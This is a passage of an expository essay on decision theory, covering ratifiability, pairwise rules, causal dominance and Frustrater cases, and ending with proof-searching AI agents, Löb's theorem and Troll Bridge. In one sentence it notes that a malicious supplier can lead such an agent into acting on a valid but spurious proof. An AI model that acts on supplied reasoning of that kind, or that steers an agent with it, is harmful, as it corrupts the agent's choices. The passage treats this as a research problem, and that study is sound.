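Gallow also discusses a slightly stronger principle, that an agent may choose an option whenever she knows it is the best, whether or not she knows that she will choose it. His example is Imogen, who is certain that her fairy godfather has predicted her choice correctly:

| | Predicted i | Predicted j |
|---|---|---|
| Take i | $0 | $2 |
| Take j | $10 | $1 |

Neither envelope is ratifiable, so Spencer's two conditions don't decide between them. His full theory, as Gallow roughly summarizes it, adds that if each of two options would look worse than the other once chosen, the agent should take the one with the higher value on the supposition that she chooses it. That value is $0 for i and $1 for j, so Imogen should take j. MaxRat also requires j, because R(i, j) is −10 and R(j, i) is −1.

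Now suppose Imogen knows she will take j. Then she knows that i contains $2 and j only $1, but Spencer's theory still requires her to take j. He accepts that cases like this are counterexamples to the stronger principle. Gallow finds the two principles equally intuitive, and thinks someone who gives up one loses little by giving up the other.

Spencer has a better reason to distinguish Imogen's case from Amelia's than Gallow allows. If Imogen acted on her knowledge and took i, she would have evidence that the godfather had predicted i and that the envelope was empty. Her knowledge supports taking i only as long as she doesn't take it, as with an elusive permission. Amelia keeps her knowledge when she acts on it, because taking a confirms that a was the better envelope. But Casey also keeps his, so his case remains a serious problem for Spencer.

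### MaxRat and the bonuses

We can apply MaxRat to Adam's boxes if we read each hypothesis that an option is rational as the supposition that he chooses it. As before, the hypothesis and the supposition coincide if he is certain that exactly one option is rational and that he will take it.

| | R for one box | R for two boxes | MaxRat requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrational Man | $10 − $120 = −$110 | $20 − $110 = −$90 | Two boxes |
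| Rational Man | $110 − $20 = $90 | $120 − $10 = $110 | Two boxes |

In the Irrational Man, Adam will regret either choice, but he will feel less regret if he takes two boxes. In the Rational Man, he will be glad of either choice, but gladder if he takes two. The bonus appears once in each row of each hypothesis table, so it cancels when we add up the rows. The totals are always $120 for one box and $140 for two.

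The verdict doesn't require Adam to be certain of his own rationality. If he thinks that whichever option he takes has a 10 percent chance of being irrational, R in the Irrational Man is −$90 for one box and −$70 for two, which is still a gap of $20.

MaxRat gives the same answers as Gaifman's rule and the diagonal rule here, but it can disagree with both. Suppose Z. pays the $100 only if Adam takes one box when taking two is the rational option. Taking one box then pays $10 under H(one) and $110 under H(two), while taking two pays $20 under either. Under Gaifman's rule, Adam ignores the bonus and takes two boxes. Under the diagonal rule, he compares $10 with $20 and also takes two. But R is −$10 for one box and −$90 for two, so MaxRat requires him to take one.

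This result is uncomfortable. Adam is certain he will leave with $10 if he takes one box and $20 if he takes two, but under MaxRat he should take the $10 because he would have less to regret. Under Spencer's provision for cases like Imogen's, he should take the $20. A defender of MaxRat can answer that Adam would be choosing the $20 only because doing so is good news about what Z. would pay, which is how one-boxers reason in Newcomb's problem. This answer will persuade only people who already think two-boxers are right to ignore such news.

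How the hypotheses are read raises a deeper problem. Suppose Adam accepts MaxRat in the original Irrational Man and concludes that taking two boxes is the only rational option. He is then certain of H(two) whatever he goes on to do. If Z. judges the option and not Adam's reasons, one box pays $110 and two boxes pay $20, whichever option we suppose he chooses. R is now $90 for one box and −$90 for two, so MaxRat requires him to take one box, which brings back the original paradox.

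Amelia doesn't have this problem. Learning that MaxRat requires b may tell her something about what she will do, but MaxRat gives the same verdict whatever she expects to do. Adam's conclusion about what is rational, by contrast, directly changes his payoffs. MaxRat therefore removes the instability that comes from predicting one's choice, but not the instability from working out whether that choice is rational.

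### Three or more options

MaxRat compares options in pairs, and with more than two options the results can form a circle. Gallow describes three boxes, P, Q and R, and a predictor who is 80 percent reliable, with his errors split evenly between the other two boxes. The predictor put $50 in R if he predicted P, $150 in P if he predicted Q, and $100 in Q if he predicted R. In each case he left the other two boxes empty.

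| Pair | Advantage of the first box if chosen | Advantage of the second box if chosen | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | $5 | −$110 | P by $115 |
| Q and R | $5 | −$75 | Q by $80 |
| R and P | −$10 | −$25 | R by $15 |

In the first row, if the agent chooses P, there is a 10 percent chance that P contains $150 and a 10 percent chance that Q contains $100, so P is better by $15 − $10 = $5 on average. If she chooses Q, Q is worth $10 on average, but P is worth 0.8 × $150 = $120.

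So P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P. Barnett's theory allows these circular preferences. Gallow thinks they are irrational, and perhaps impossible, so he adds a procedure adapted from a voting method by Nicolaus Tideman. The agent lists the pairwise results from the largest margin to the smallest, then works down the list, deleting any result that would complete a circle with the ones above it. Here she keeps P over Q and Q over R, deletes R over P, and therefore takes P.

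The pairwise procedure also gives a sensible answer in Three Shells. B and C each beat A, with an R of 9 against 5, and tie with each other, so the agent can take either. Spencer objected that a rule of Gallow's requires shell A. That objection doesn't apply to the pairwise procedure, because the rule he described compares each option only with its best alternative.

It does make the choice between two options depend on a third. If the agent can choose only between P and R, she should take R, but if Q is also available, she should take P. This seems to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option can't make an impermissible option permissible. A diner in an old joke violates this principle when he prefers steak to chicken but orders the chicken after hearing that the restaurant also has fish.

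Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* shows that other theories share MaxRat's problem. It describes three more boxes, A, B and C, and another predictor who is 80 percent reliable. If the predictor expected A, he put $100 in B and a bill for $100, which the agent would have to pay, in C. If he expected B, the $100 is in C and the bill in A, and if he expected C, the $100 is in A and the bill in B. In a choice between A and B alone, B is better by $70 on average, whether the agent supposes that she chooses A or B. In the same way, C is better than B, and A is better than C. Any theory that requires an option when it would look better whichever one the agent chose must require the better box in each of these pairs. MaxRat, Spencer's rule and the ordinary causal rule are all theories of this kind. If such a theory permits a box when all three are available, it must forbid that box in a choice against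 one of the others.

The agent can also lose money. Suppose an assistant collects the box for her, and the prediction concerns the box he finally takes. She asks for A. He offers to bring B instead for $60, and tells her that C is no longer available. B is better than A by $70, so she should pay. He makes a similar offer if she first asks for B or C. The box she gets is worth nothing on average, so she loses $60 each time, although she could have had the same box for free.

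Barnett and Ralph Wedgwood give up the independence principle. Gallow keeps it, but argues that the third box isn't irrelevant. A guest whose boss offers him soda or beer might choose soda so as not to look like a drunk, but choose beer if the boss also offers whiskey, because beer then makes a different impression. Gallow thinks that adding C to A and B also changes the choice between them. It gives the agent a new reason to prefer A to B, since A is better than C and C is better than B. His amended principle therefore doesn't apply if a new option creates a circle of pairwise preferences.

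The comparison with whiskey is not very convincing. The whiskey changes what the boss would infer from the guest's drink, but the third box changes neither the contents of A and B nor what choosing one of them would reveal. Gallow's amendment makes an exception for exactly the cases that would refute the principle, and someone who doesn't already accept the pairwise verdicts has little reason to adopt it. The amendment also doesn't recover the agent's $60. Gallow compares her losses to a tragedy of the commons between her earlier and later selves. Each of her choices is rational, but she would do better if she could commit to a plan.

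Spencer argues that whether an option is permissible must sometimes depend on which other options are available. He holds that an option is required if it causally dominates every alternative, as in Newcomb's problem. But variants of a case called the Frustrater lead him to think that a causally dominated option is sometimes permissible when there are several others. If we remove everything except such an option and one that dominates it, the dominated option is no longer permissible, because the other option is then required. So no rule that scores each option independently of the others can give the right answer in both situations.

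The bonuses don't create these circles. Gaifman's coin toss gives Adam a third option, worth $15 on average without the bonus. In the Irrational Man, if we suppose that tossing is his rational choice, the toss earns no bonus, and taking one box or two earns the extra $100. MaxRat then ranks two boxes above the toss and the toss above one box, with a gap of $10 in each case. If Z. pays the same bonus for every irrational option, or for every rational one, the gap between two options is always twice the difference between their payoffs without the bonus, so MaxRat ranks any number of options as if Z. had offered no bonus. A circle can arise only if an option's payoff depends on *which* of the other options is the rational one.

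## Which dominance arguments survive

In both of Adam's problems, each option is better under one of the two hypotheses, so neither option dominates the other. Dominance does apply to a variant of Newcomb's problem in which an arbiter replaces the predictor. The arbiter knows which options are rational but does not predict what the agent will do. Yesterday he put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if taking that box alone is the only rational option, and left it empty otherwise. The transparent box contains $1,000, and the agent knows all of this.

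| | H(one): only one box is rational | H(two): only two boxes is rational |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Three comparisons on one table

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more under either hypothesis, so comparing the rows favors two boxes. The diagonal rule compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and favors one box. Comparing the cells within a single column tests whether a hypothesis is stable, meaning that the supposedly rational option would be best if the hypothesis were true. H(two) is stable, because $1,000 is better than nothing. H(one) is not, because the agent could then get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

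The two columns leave out the possibilities that both options are permissible and that neither is. In either case the arbiter leaves the box empty, so adding columns for them would repeat the right-hand column. Taking two boxes therefore still dominates when all four possibilities are included, and {two boxes} is the only consistent assignment.

Here are the same comparisons for some earlier problems. The last row is a version of Three Shells in which the money depends on which shell is the only rational choice, rather than on a prediction.

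| Problem | Dominant row | Best diagonal cell | Stable hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with the arbiter | Two boxes | One box | H(two) |
| Irrational Man | None | Two boxes | None |
| Rational Man | None | Two boxes | H(one) and H(two) |
| Three Shells with hypotheses | None | B and C, tied | H(A) |

In the first problem, the row and column comparisons both favor two-boxing, but they are not two separate arguments for it. When there are only two options and no ties, an option dominates exactly when its hypothesis is the only stable one, because both tests compare the same pairs of cells. With three options, the tests can give different results. If an option dominates all the others, its hypothesis is still the only stable one, but shell A's hypothesis is the only stable one even though shell A doesn't dominate any other option.

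Evidential decision theory can favor one box here, as it does in Newcomb's problem, if the agent is unsure which choice is rational. Suppose she thinks the two hypotheses equally likely, and thinks she will choose rationally with probability r whichever is true. Given that she takes one box, the million is there with probability r, so one box has the higher evidential expected value if r is above 50.05 percent. But if she concludes that one box is the only rational option, she becomes certain that the opaque box is full. Taking both boxes is then no longer evidence that it is empty, and is worth $1,001,000 to her against $1,000,000 for taking one. The evidential rule therefore can't support one-boxing for an agent who knows what the rule requires of her, which leaves the diagonal rule as the only one that favors one box.

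### The condition on comparing rows

Comparing rows is legitimate only if the choice doesn't influence which hypothesis is true. Otherwise it repeats the mistake of refusing to pay the Extortionist.

The arbiter's problem seems to meet this condition. He looks at which options are rational for anyone in the agent's position, and nothing she does now will change that. The condition would not be met if he waited until she had chosen, and put the million in the box only if she had taken it alone for good reasons. An agent with some control over her reasons would then have some control over the money, so the fact that taking two boxes pays $1,000 more in each column would not show that she should take both.

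Independence can also fail when we judge the option and ignore the agent's reasons. On Spencer's account of Joy, creating her is required if we create her and merely permissible if we don't, so what we do helps determine what we were permitted to do. If choices about money worked this way, the agent's choice could affect which column she was in. Most decision theorists take what is rational to depend on the agent's beliefs, desires and options before she chooses, and on that view independence holds.

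The dominance argument for taking both boxes also depends on the principle that a causally dominated option is never permissible, which Spencer and Wells reject.

### A forgotten calculation

Spencer and Wells first attack the causal rule, then adapt their examples to attack causal dominance. In the Fire, a firefighter on her way to a burning building can enter by the left, middle or right door. She doesn't know exactly where the residents are, so she calculates the causal expected value of each door and writes the results on a card: 0 for the left, 9 for the middle and 10 for the right. When she reaches the building, the card is gone. She remembers that the middle door had the 9, but not which of the other doors had the 10 and which the 0. Everyone inside would die before she could repeat the calculation.

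Spencer and Wells think the firefighter is rationally required to use the middle door, although the right door has the highest causal expected value. This seems correct. The case has the same structure as their three boxes containing $0, $9 and $10, except that she is uncertain about expected values rather than values. They suggest that she should average again, over the possible expected values. If she thinks the expected value of 10 is equally likely to belong to either outer door, each of those doors averages 5 and the middle door averages 9.

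The Dominating Fire adds that the right door causally dominates the other two, which the firefighter hasn't noticed. These numbers of rescues would fit, if she thinks the residents are equally likely to be upstairs or downstairs:

| | Residents upstairs | Residents downstairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle door | 7 | 11 | 9 |
| Right door | 8 | 12 | 10 |

Spencer and Wells imagine that she has all these payoffs in her memory but would need time to survey them. Since her choice doesn't affect where the residents are, the right door causally dominates the middle one. But she can't tell this in time, so the middle door is still the rational choice.

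### The Frustrater

The firefighter's trouble is that she can't calculate fast enough. The second example concerns an ideal agent, who knows her own beliefs and desires and sees every logical consequence of what she believes. She can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes hold $100 between them, and a reliable predictor called the Frustrater distributed it yesterday:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted the envelope |
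|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The envelope never has the highest causal expected value. Let p, q and r be the agent's credences in the three predictions, which add up to 1. Then:

CEV(A) = $100q + $50r

CEV(B) = $100p + $50r

CEV(A) + CEV(B) = $100(p + q + r) = $100

The expected values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box is always worth $50 or more, and under the causal rule she may not take the envelope, whatever she believes. Yet whichever box she takes will probably be empty. If the Frustrater is right 90 percent of the time and splits his errors evenly between the other two predictions, either box is worth only $7.50 given that she takes it. Spencer and Wells hold that she is rationally required to take the envelope.

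Such problems can arise without a mysterious predictor. Spencer and Wells describe a commuter who can go home by ferry or by either of two highways. Each day, one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but the slow one varies from day to day. Because commuters think alike, her choosing a highway is evidence that it will be the slow one.

An agent who could toss a coin to choose between the boxes would expect $50 whatever the prediction was, which is more than the envelope contains. The example must therefore assume that she can't randomize, or that the Frustrater punishes people who do. Someone might instead split the choice in two, so that the agent first decides whether to rule out the envelope and then picks a box. The causal rule then tells her to take the envelope. Spencer and Wells reply that this is a different problem, that the Frustrater might punish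 her for ruling out the envelope, and that other counterexamples to the causal rule can't be split this way.

### Choosing a dominated option

The Frustrater is not a counterexample to causal dominance, because each box is worse than the envelope in one column and so neither box dominates it. To get a counterexample, Spencer and Wells introduce the Semi-Frustrater, a predictor who scans only half of the agent's brain. The agent can press a white or a black button, with either hand, and receives what is in the box of that color. The predictor put $100 in the box of the color the agent was not expected to press, and nothing in the other. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor is 90 percent reliable about right-handed presses and only 50 percent reliable about left-handed ones.

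| | White box has $100 | Black box has $100 | Average if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| White button, right hand | $105 | $5 | $15 |
| White button, left hand | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Black button, right hand | $5 | $105 | $15 |
| Black button, left hand | $0 | $100 | $50 |

The last column follows from the predictor's reliability. Pressing with the right hand gives a 10 percent chance of the $100, plus $5 for certain, while pressing with the left hand gives a 50 percent chance of the $100.

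The agent can't influence what is in the boxes, so pressing either button with her right hand causally dominates pressing it with her left. Spencer and Wells nonetheless think she must use her left hand but may press either button. If they are right, an ideal agent must choose a causally dominated option.

Gallow's procedure for combining MaxRat's pairwise results also selects a left-handed press here. Each right-handed press beats the left-handed press of the same button by only $10, while each left-handed press beats the right-handed press of the other button by $70. These results form a cycle, and dropping one of the $10 results leaves a left-handed press ranked first. So a rule that never prefers a causally dominated option when there are two options can still permit one when there are four.

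The example undermines only some uses of causal dominance. Each right-handed press dominates only one other option, whereas taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem dominates every alternative. Spencer and Wells hold that an ideal agent must choose an option that causally dominates all the others whenever there is one. Even this weaker principle fails for the firefighter, who hasn't had time to notice that the right door is such an option.

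### Guidance and actual value

Spencer and Wells explain these failures by distinguishing two senses of "ought". An agent objectively ought to do whatever has the highest actual value, whether or not she can tell what that is. What she rationally ought to do must be able to guide her choice.

Spencer and Wells think that causal expected value can't always guide an agent and that actual value sometimes can. They reject a test many philosophers accept, on which a quantity can guide an agent if and only if her beliefs and desires determine which options maximize it. The firefighter's beliefs and desires determine that the right door has the highest causal expected value, but she can't use this fact. And an agent can sometimes know which option has the highest actual value, even though her beliefs and desires don't determine it.

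On their view, an agent instead needs what they call stable access to the quantity. She has stable access if she can know that a particular option maximizes the quantity, both now and on the supposition that she chooses it. Spencer uses the same condition for the traveler avoiding Death.

Spencer and Wells illustrate the need for stability with four boxes. The two in the middle are transparent and contain $9 each. The two outer boxes are opaque; one contains $10 and the other is empty. A reliable predictor put the $10 in the far-right box if he expected the agent to take either box on the left, and in the far-left box if he expected her to take either box on the right. She believes she will take the middle-left box, so she can know that the far-right box contains $10. But taking that box would give her good evidence that it was empty. They think she should take one of the $9 boxes, even though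 she knows another box contains more.

Their new argument for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem replaces the dominance principle with a principle about stable access:

- P1. If an agent is stably in a position to know that an option is the only one with the highest actual value, she is required to choose it.
- P2. In Newcomb's problem, the agent is stably in a position to know this of taking both boxes.
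- C. Therefore she is required to take both boxes.

She knows that taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one, even though she doesn't know whether they contain $1,000 or $1,001,000 in total. Supposing that she takes both doesn't undermine this knowledge. Dominance still helps show that P2 is true, but the argument no longer assumes that every dominated option is impermissible. With the Semi-Frustrater, the agent couldn't stably know any option to be best. If she expects to press the white button with her right hand, for example, she should also expect to find the $100 in the black box.

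One-boxers will probably have to reject P1. Spencer and Wells think the best way for one-boxers to do this is to adopt a reading of "objectively" suggested by Arif Ahmed, a committed one-boxer. On this reading, we ask which option would have the highest evidential expected value if the agent learned every fact about which her choice gives her no evidence. In Newcomb's problem, her choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box, so she doesn't learn its contents, and taking one box comes out best.

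Spencer and Wells object that the suggestion gives the wrong answer in the Frustrater case. If box A in fact contains $100, it seems the agent objectively ought to take it, but Ahmed's quantity favors the $40 envelope. This is a strong objection to treating his quantity as an account of what would in fact be best. A one-boxer could still deny that rational advice must match what would in fact be best whenever the agent can know what that is. The denial is less strange than it sounds, because one-boxers already take this view of Newcomb's problem.

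The new argument applies directly to the arbiter's boxes. Whichever option is rational, taking both gets the agent $1,000 more, and she can still know this if she supposes that she takes both or that taking both is the rational choice. In the Irrational Man, however, P1 implies that Adam can't be stably in a position to know which option has the higher actual value. If he were stably in a position to know that two boxes did, two boxes would be the only rational option. But then one box would pay $110 and two boxes only $20, so he couldn't have known it. The same reasoning rules out stable knowledge that one box is better, since two boxes would then pay $120.

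P1 therefore doesn't generate a paradox, but it implies that Adam can't stably know which option pays more. If Z. judges only the option and not Adam's reasons, Adam could calculate every payoff from the list of permissible options, so he can't stably know that list either. A perfect reasoner would then sometimes be unable to find out which options rationality permits, which is awkward for an account on which rationality must be able to guide choice.

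### Defending causal dominance

Defenders of causal dominance can easily answer the Fire by saying that decision theory is only about ideal agents, who never forget a calculation, or by limiting the principle to cases where the agent knows that one option dominates another. Spencer and Wells discuss a similar principle from Ahmed, who thinks it makes the best case for two-boxing. Ahmed's principle counts an option as irrational if the agent knows that some identifiable alternative would have left her better off in her actual situation. The Semi-Frustrater is a counterexample to this principle too, because the agent knows that she gives up $5 by using her left hand.

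So the dispute depends on the Semi-Frustrater. Spencer and Wells acknowledge that many experts regard the ban on dominated options as sacrosanct, and Spencer lists William Harper and James Joyce among those who keep the causal rule despite unstable cases. A defender of the ban can repeat the reasoning for two-boxing almost unchanged. The money is already in one of the boxes, and whichever button the agent presses with her left hand, she would have received $5 more by pressing it with her right. People who regularly use their left hands end up richer, but one-boxers also end up richer than two-boxers, and defenders of two-boxing don't accept that as a reason to take one box.

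Spencer and Wells reply that an agent who sets out to maximize causal expected value in Newcomb's problem can be confident that she will take both boxes and that doing so maximizes that value. With the Semi-Frustrater, once she is confident which option she will choose, she is also confident that it won't maximize causal expected value. They add that left-handers and right-handers choose in rooms with the same $105 available, whereas one-boxers usually choose in rooms that contain $1 million.

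This reply shows why the agent can't be guided by causal expected value, but not yet why she must use her left hand. For that, Spencer and Wells need something else for her to maximize. They propose the most causally detailed expected value to which she has stable access, but leave the full theory to other work. Without that theory, the main support for the left hand is that an average of $50 is more than an average of $15. Those averages reflect what her choice reveals about a prediction, and two-boxers already hold that she should ignore this kind of evidence.

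The verdict also changes if we remove the black button, because pressing the white button with the right hand then dominates the agent's only alternative. So adding a button that she needn't press makes it rational to give up $5. Spencer accepts this, but a defender of causal dominance can take it as a reason to doubt the judgment about the left hand.

A different challenge comes from determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023) responds to a dilemma that Ahmed and Adam Elga developed. Suppose an agent is very confident in D, a deterministic theory of the laws. In the first problem, she wins a prize if she raises her hand and D is true, or if she doesn't raise it and D is false. She should clearly raise it.

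In the second problem, let H completely describe the past conditions that, under D, lead to her raising her hand. She gets a large sum m if H is true, whatever she does, and a small extra sum t if she doesn't raise her hand. Since H is about the past, not raising her hand causally dominates raising it. Elga proves that no single set of credences can make the causal rule give both answers.

His proof uses her probabilities on the causal supposition that she performs each act:

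| | D and H | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Don't raise hand | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because D and H together guarantee that she raises her hand, while D without H guarantees that she doesn't. The letters stand for positive numbers. In the first problem, raising her hand is better only if a is greater than d + f, so a + b − d must be greater than b + f. In the second problem, raising her hand is worth m(a + b) and not raising it is worth md + t, so not raising it is better only if a + b − d is less than t/m. If t is small enough compared with m, the two conditions can't both hold. But a causal decision theorist wants her to take the extra money however small it is.

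Fusco replies that Elga's proof assumes that the agent approaches both problems with the same credences. In Brian Skyrms's version of causal decision theory, an agent's credences about her own acts change as she deliberates, and her credences about the predictions change with them. Since the laws work like a predictor of her acts, she needn't evaluate the two problems with the same credences.

This reply may save two-boxing from Elga's proof, but it helps less with the Frustrater. If deliberation leaves the agent evenly divided between the boxes, each is worth $50 to her and the envelope is still worth less, but as soon as she picks a box, she expects it to be empty.

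Elga's zeros also matter for rationality hypotheses, because an agent who is certain that she will choose rationally gives zero credence to the combination of H(one) with taking both boxes. Defenders of the diagonal rule cite this as a reason to ignore that cell. But if the combination is strictly impossible, the hypotheses no longer count as states in the ordinary sense, since a state must be compatible with every option. Dominance reasoning therefore requires that she could choose irrationally, even if she is certain she won't.

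### Where each principle applies

The philosopher Williamson regards dominance principles as valid only in particular domains. On a view like this, the Extortionist falls outside the domain of dominance, and doesn't discredit it any more than a curved surface discredits plane geometry. That suits the present cases, where the same comparison of rows is sound for the arbiter's boxes and disastrous for the moviegoer. The view doesn't settle where the boundary lies, which is what the dispute over the Semi-Frustrater is about.

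| Principle | Condition it needs | Case where it fails or gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Never choose an option whose row is worse in every column | The choice doesn't influence which column is the true one | The Extortionist |
| Never choose a causally dominated option | The agent has stable access to actual value or causal expected value, according to Spencer and Wells | The Semi-Frustrater, the Dominating Fire |
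| Choose an option that causally dominates all the others | The agent is able to work out that it does | The Dominating Fire |
| Choose the option with the best diagonal cell | The agent has a reason to ignore every other cell | The arbiter's boxes, where two boxes always pays $1,000 more |
| Choose the option whose hypothesis is stable | Exactly one hypothesis is stable | The Irrational Man has none, and the Rational Man has two |
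| Choose the option that one stably knows to have the highest actual value | There is such an option | The Frustrater, the Irrational Man |

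## Agents that prove theorems about their own choices

Suppose the agent is a computer program with a complete description of its surroundings and its own code. Which option it takes is then a mathematical fact, like the result of dividing 507 by 13. To evaluate the other options, it has to suppose something impossible, as the diagonal rule sometimes does. Researchers in artificial intelligence study such programs as idealized agents because what a program supposes and what follows from it can be stated exactly.

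Benson-Tilsen (2014) credits Vladimir Slepnev with a precise model of an agent that acts on what it can prove about the consequences of its options. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a version that works down a list of payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff, the agent checks each option for a proof of "if I take this option, I get this payoff". It takes the first option with such a proof, or a default option if it finds none. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also describe programs and proofs. No computer could run this procedure, because no program can always tell whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of the best choice, not as a practical method.

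An agent that proves theorems about its own choices can account for copies of itself without being told where they are. In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it can prove from the shared code that each player gets $3 if it cooperates and $1 if it defects, so it cooperates. The diagonal rule gives the same answer, but this agent needs no premise about which option is rational.

### Taking $5 instead of $10

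In the logic these agents use, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. An agent that can prove it won't take an option can therefore prove that the option would pay any amount at all. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and gets whichever it takes. The agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one payoff and taking the $10 leads to a lower one. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise. If it searches for long enough, it always finds one and takes the $5.

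The explanation is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. The system can therefore prove this implication only for statements it can prove anyway. This is surprising because one might expect a reliable system to be able to prove the implication for every statement.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence S: "If S is provable, then P." Assume that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", and suppose that S is provable. Then the system can also prove that S is provable, and combining this with S gives a proof of P. By the assumption, P is then true. So if S is provable, P is true, which is what S states. The system has now proved S, so it can prove that S is provable, and P follows.

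In the choice between the two bills, let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". Suppose P is provable. The agent will then find the proof and take the $5. This makes the first half of P true, and the second half is true because its condition is false: the agent doesn't take the $10. So if P is provable, it is true. The agent can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and it takes the $5.

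Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although every step is valid. The agent expects to get nothing by taking the $10 because it won't take it, and that expectation is why it won't. It therefore never finds out what taking the $10 would have yielded.

Soares and Fallenstein's agent avoids this mistake by looking for the best payoff first. It can prove that taking the $10 pays $10, so it takes the $10. In general, it takes the option its proof is about, so the proof's supposition is true and the agent gets the payoff it proved. If it could prove that it won't take some option, it could also prove that the option would pay the maximum. It would then take that option, unless it had already found another that pays as much. Other designs include this safeguard as an explicit "chicken rule", under which the agent takes any option it can prove it won't take.

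Other repairs are less reliable. An agent that considers the shortest proofs first will take the $10, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can also be short, and may be the shortest ones if the environment is hard to predict. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that checks a proof someone else supplies and acts on it if it is valid, which lets a malicious supplier give it a valid but spurious proof. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which these proof-searching agents are meant to make precise.) Limiting the agent's computing power doesn't guarantee an escape either, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited time and memory.

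A little uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end in disaster, because a damaged agent would do other foolish things too. If it goes left for this reason, it has learned nothing about the right-hand path itself.

### Troll Bridge

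Troll Bridge is a problem for agents that have the chicken rule or its equivalent. Sam Eisenstat worked out the results, and Demski wrote them up. The agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's logic is inconsistent, meaning that it can prove a contradiction. Like Z., the troll cares how well the agent reasons.

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
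|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

Almost all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, in which case crossing is safe. The agent looks for a proof that crossing pays 10, then that staying pays 10, then that crossing pays 0, then that staying pays 0. It acts on the first proof it finds, and stays if it finds none. Let L be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The derivation goes as follows:

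1. Suppose that PA proves L.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0.
4. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. Anything follows from a false supposition, so PA also proves that crossing pays 10. The agent's first search therefore succeeds, and PA can verify this and prove that the agent crosses.
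6. PA has now proved both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent.
7. The troll destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
8. Lines 2 to 7 show that if the agent crosses, it gets −10. This is L, so if PA proves L, then L is true.
9. PA can carry out this whole argument itself. By Löb's theorem, it proves L.

The agent can also prove that staying yields a payoff of 0. If PA is consistent, the agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it stays and does not get the 10.

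The agent's decision to stay is understandable. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so an agent that acts only on proofs can't establish that the bridge is safe. But the agent also becomes certain that the bridge would *not* be safe, which is strange because it should at most be unsure.

A version with probabilities makes the mistake clearer. This agent maximizes evidential expected value, gives probability 0 to anything its logic can refute, and stays if the options tie. It also has a chicken rule: if its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. If the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, it will never cross for the sake of expected value. So if it does cross, the chicken rule must be the reason, and the troll destroys the bridge. Löb's theorem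 again turns this into a proof that crossing yields −10. However small the loss, even a millionth of a unit, the agent would still give up the 10, because it is certain of the explosion and doesn't weigh the risk.

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant finds the same kind of spurious reasoning in agents that learn to assign probabilities to mathematical statements they haven't yet proved. The usual remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each option at random. But if the troll also punishes random crossings, such an agent could cross safely for a long time, then discover the proof and stop crossing.

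### Reasoning backward from the choice

Critics of the derivation mainly object to line 3, where the agent reasons from its crossing back to the proofs that must have led to it. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which discusses the example behind Troll Bridge, calls this step causally backwards. The proof search causes the choice, so supposing a different choice should not change what the search found. The step is logically valid, but it isn't the kind of reasoning we mean when we ask what would happen if the agent crossed.

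A chess player would make a similar mistake if she saw that risking her queen would force checkmate in four moves, but reasoned that only bad players risk their queens and that a bad player would fail to complete the checkmate. She would be judging the move by what it suggests about her before working out its consequences.

The alternative is to change the choice and its effects while leaving its causes alone. Causal decision theorists already do this when they hold the past fixed. In Troll Bridge, one would also hold fixed whether PA is consistent, since crossing can't affect that. If c is the agent's credence that PA is consistent, then:

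Cross: c × 10 + (1 − c) × (−10) = 20c − 10

Stay: 0

The agent should therefore cross if c is above one half, which seems right. With a smaller loss, it should cross at a lower credence.

Deciding which mathematical facts to hold fixed is harder in general. If the agent supposes that only its own act changes, it loses its reason to cooperate with an exact copy, since the copy's choice stays the same. A commenter on *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* makes a related objection, that a proposed repair of the $5 and $10 case works there but amounts to ordinary causal reasoning, and may fail in other problems that proof-searching agents were supposed to solve. Soares and Fallenstein would instead have the agent suppose that its algorithm's output changes, which also changes the choice of every copy. This could let the agent both cross the bridge and cooperate with its copy, but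 they admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how such a change would affect other algorithms, or which laws of logic it would break.

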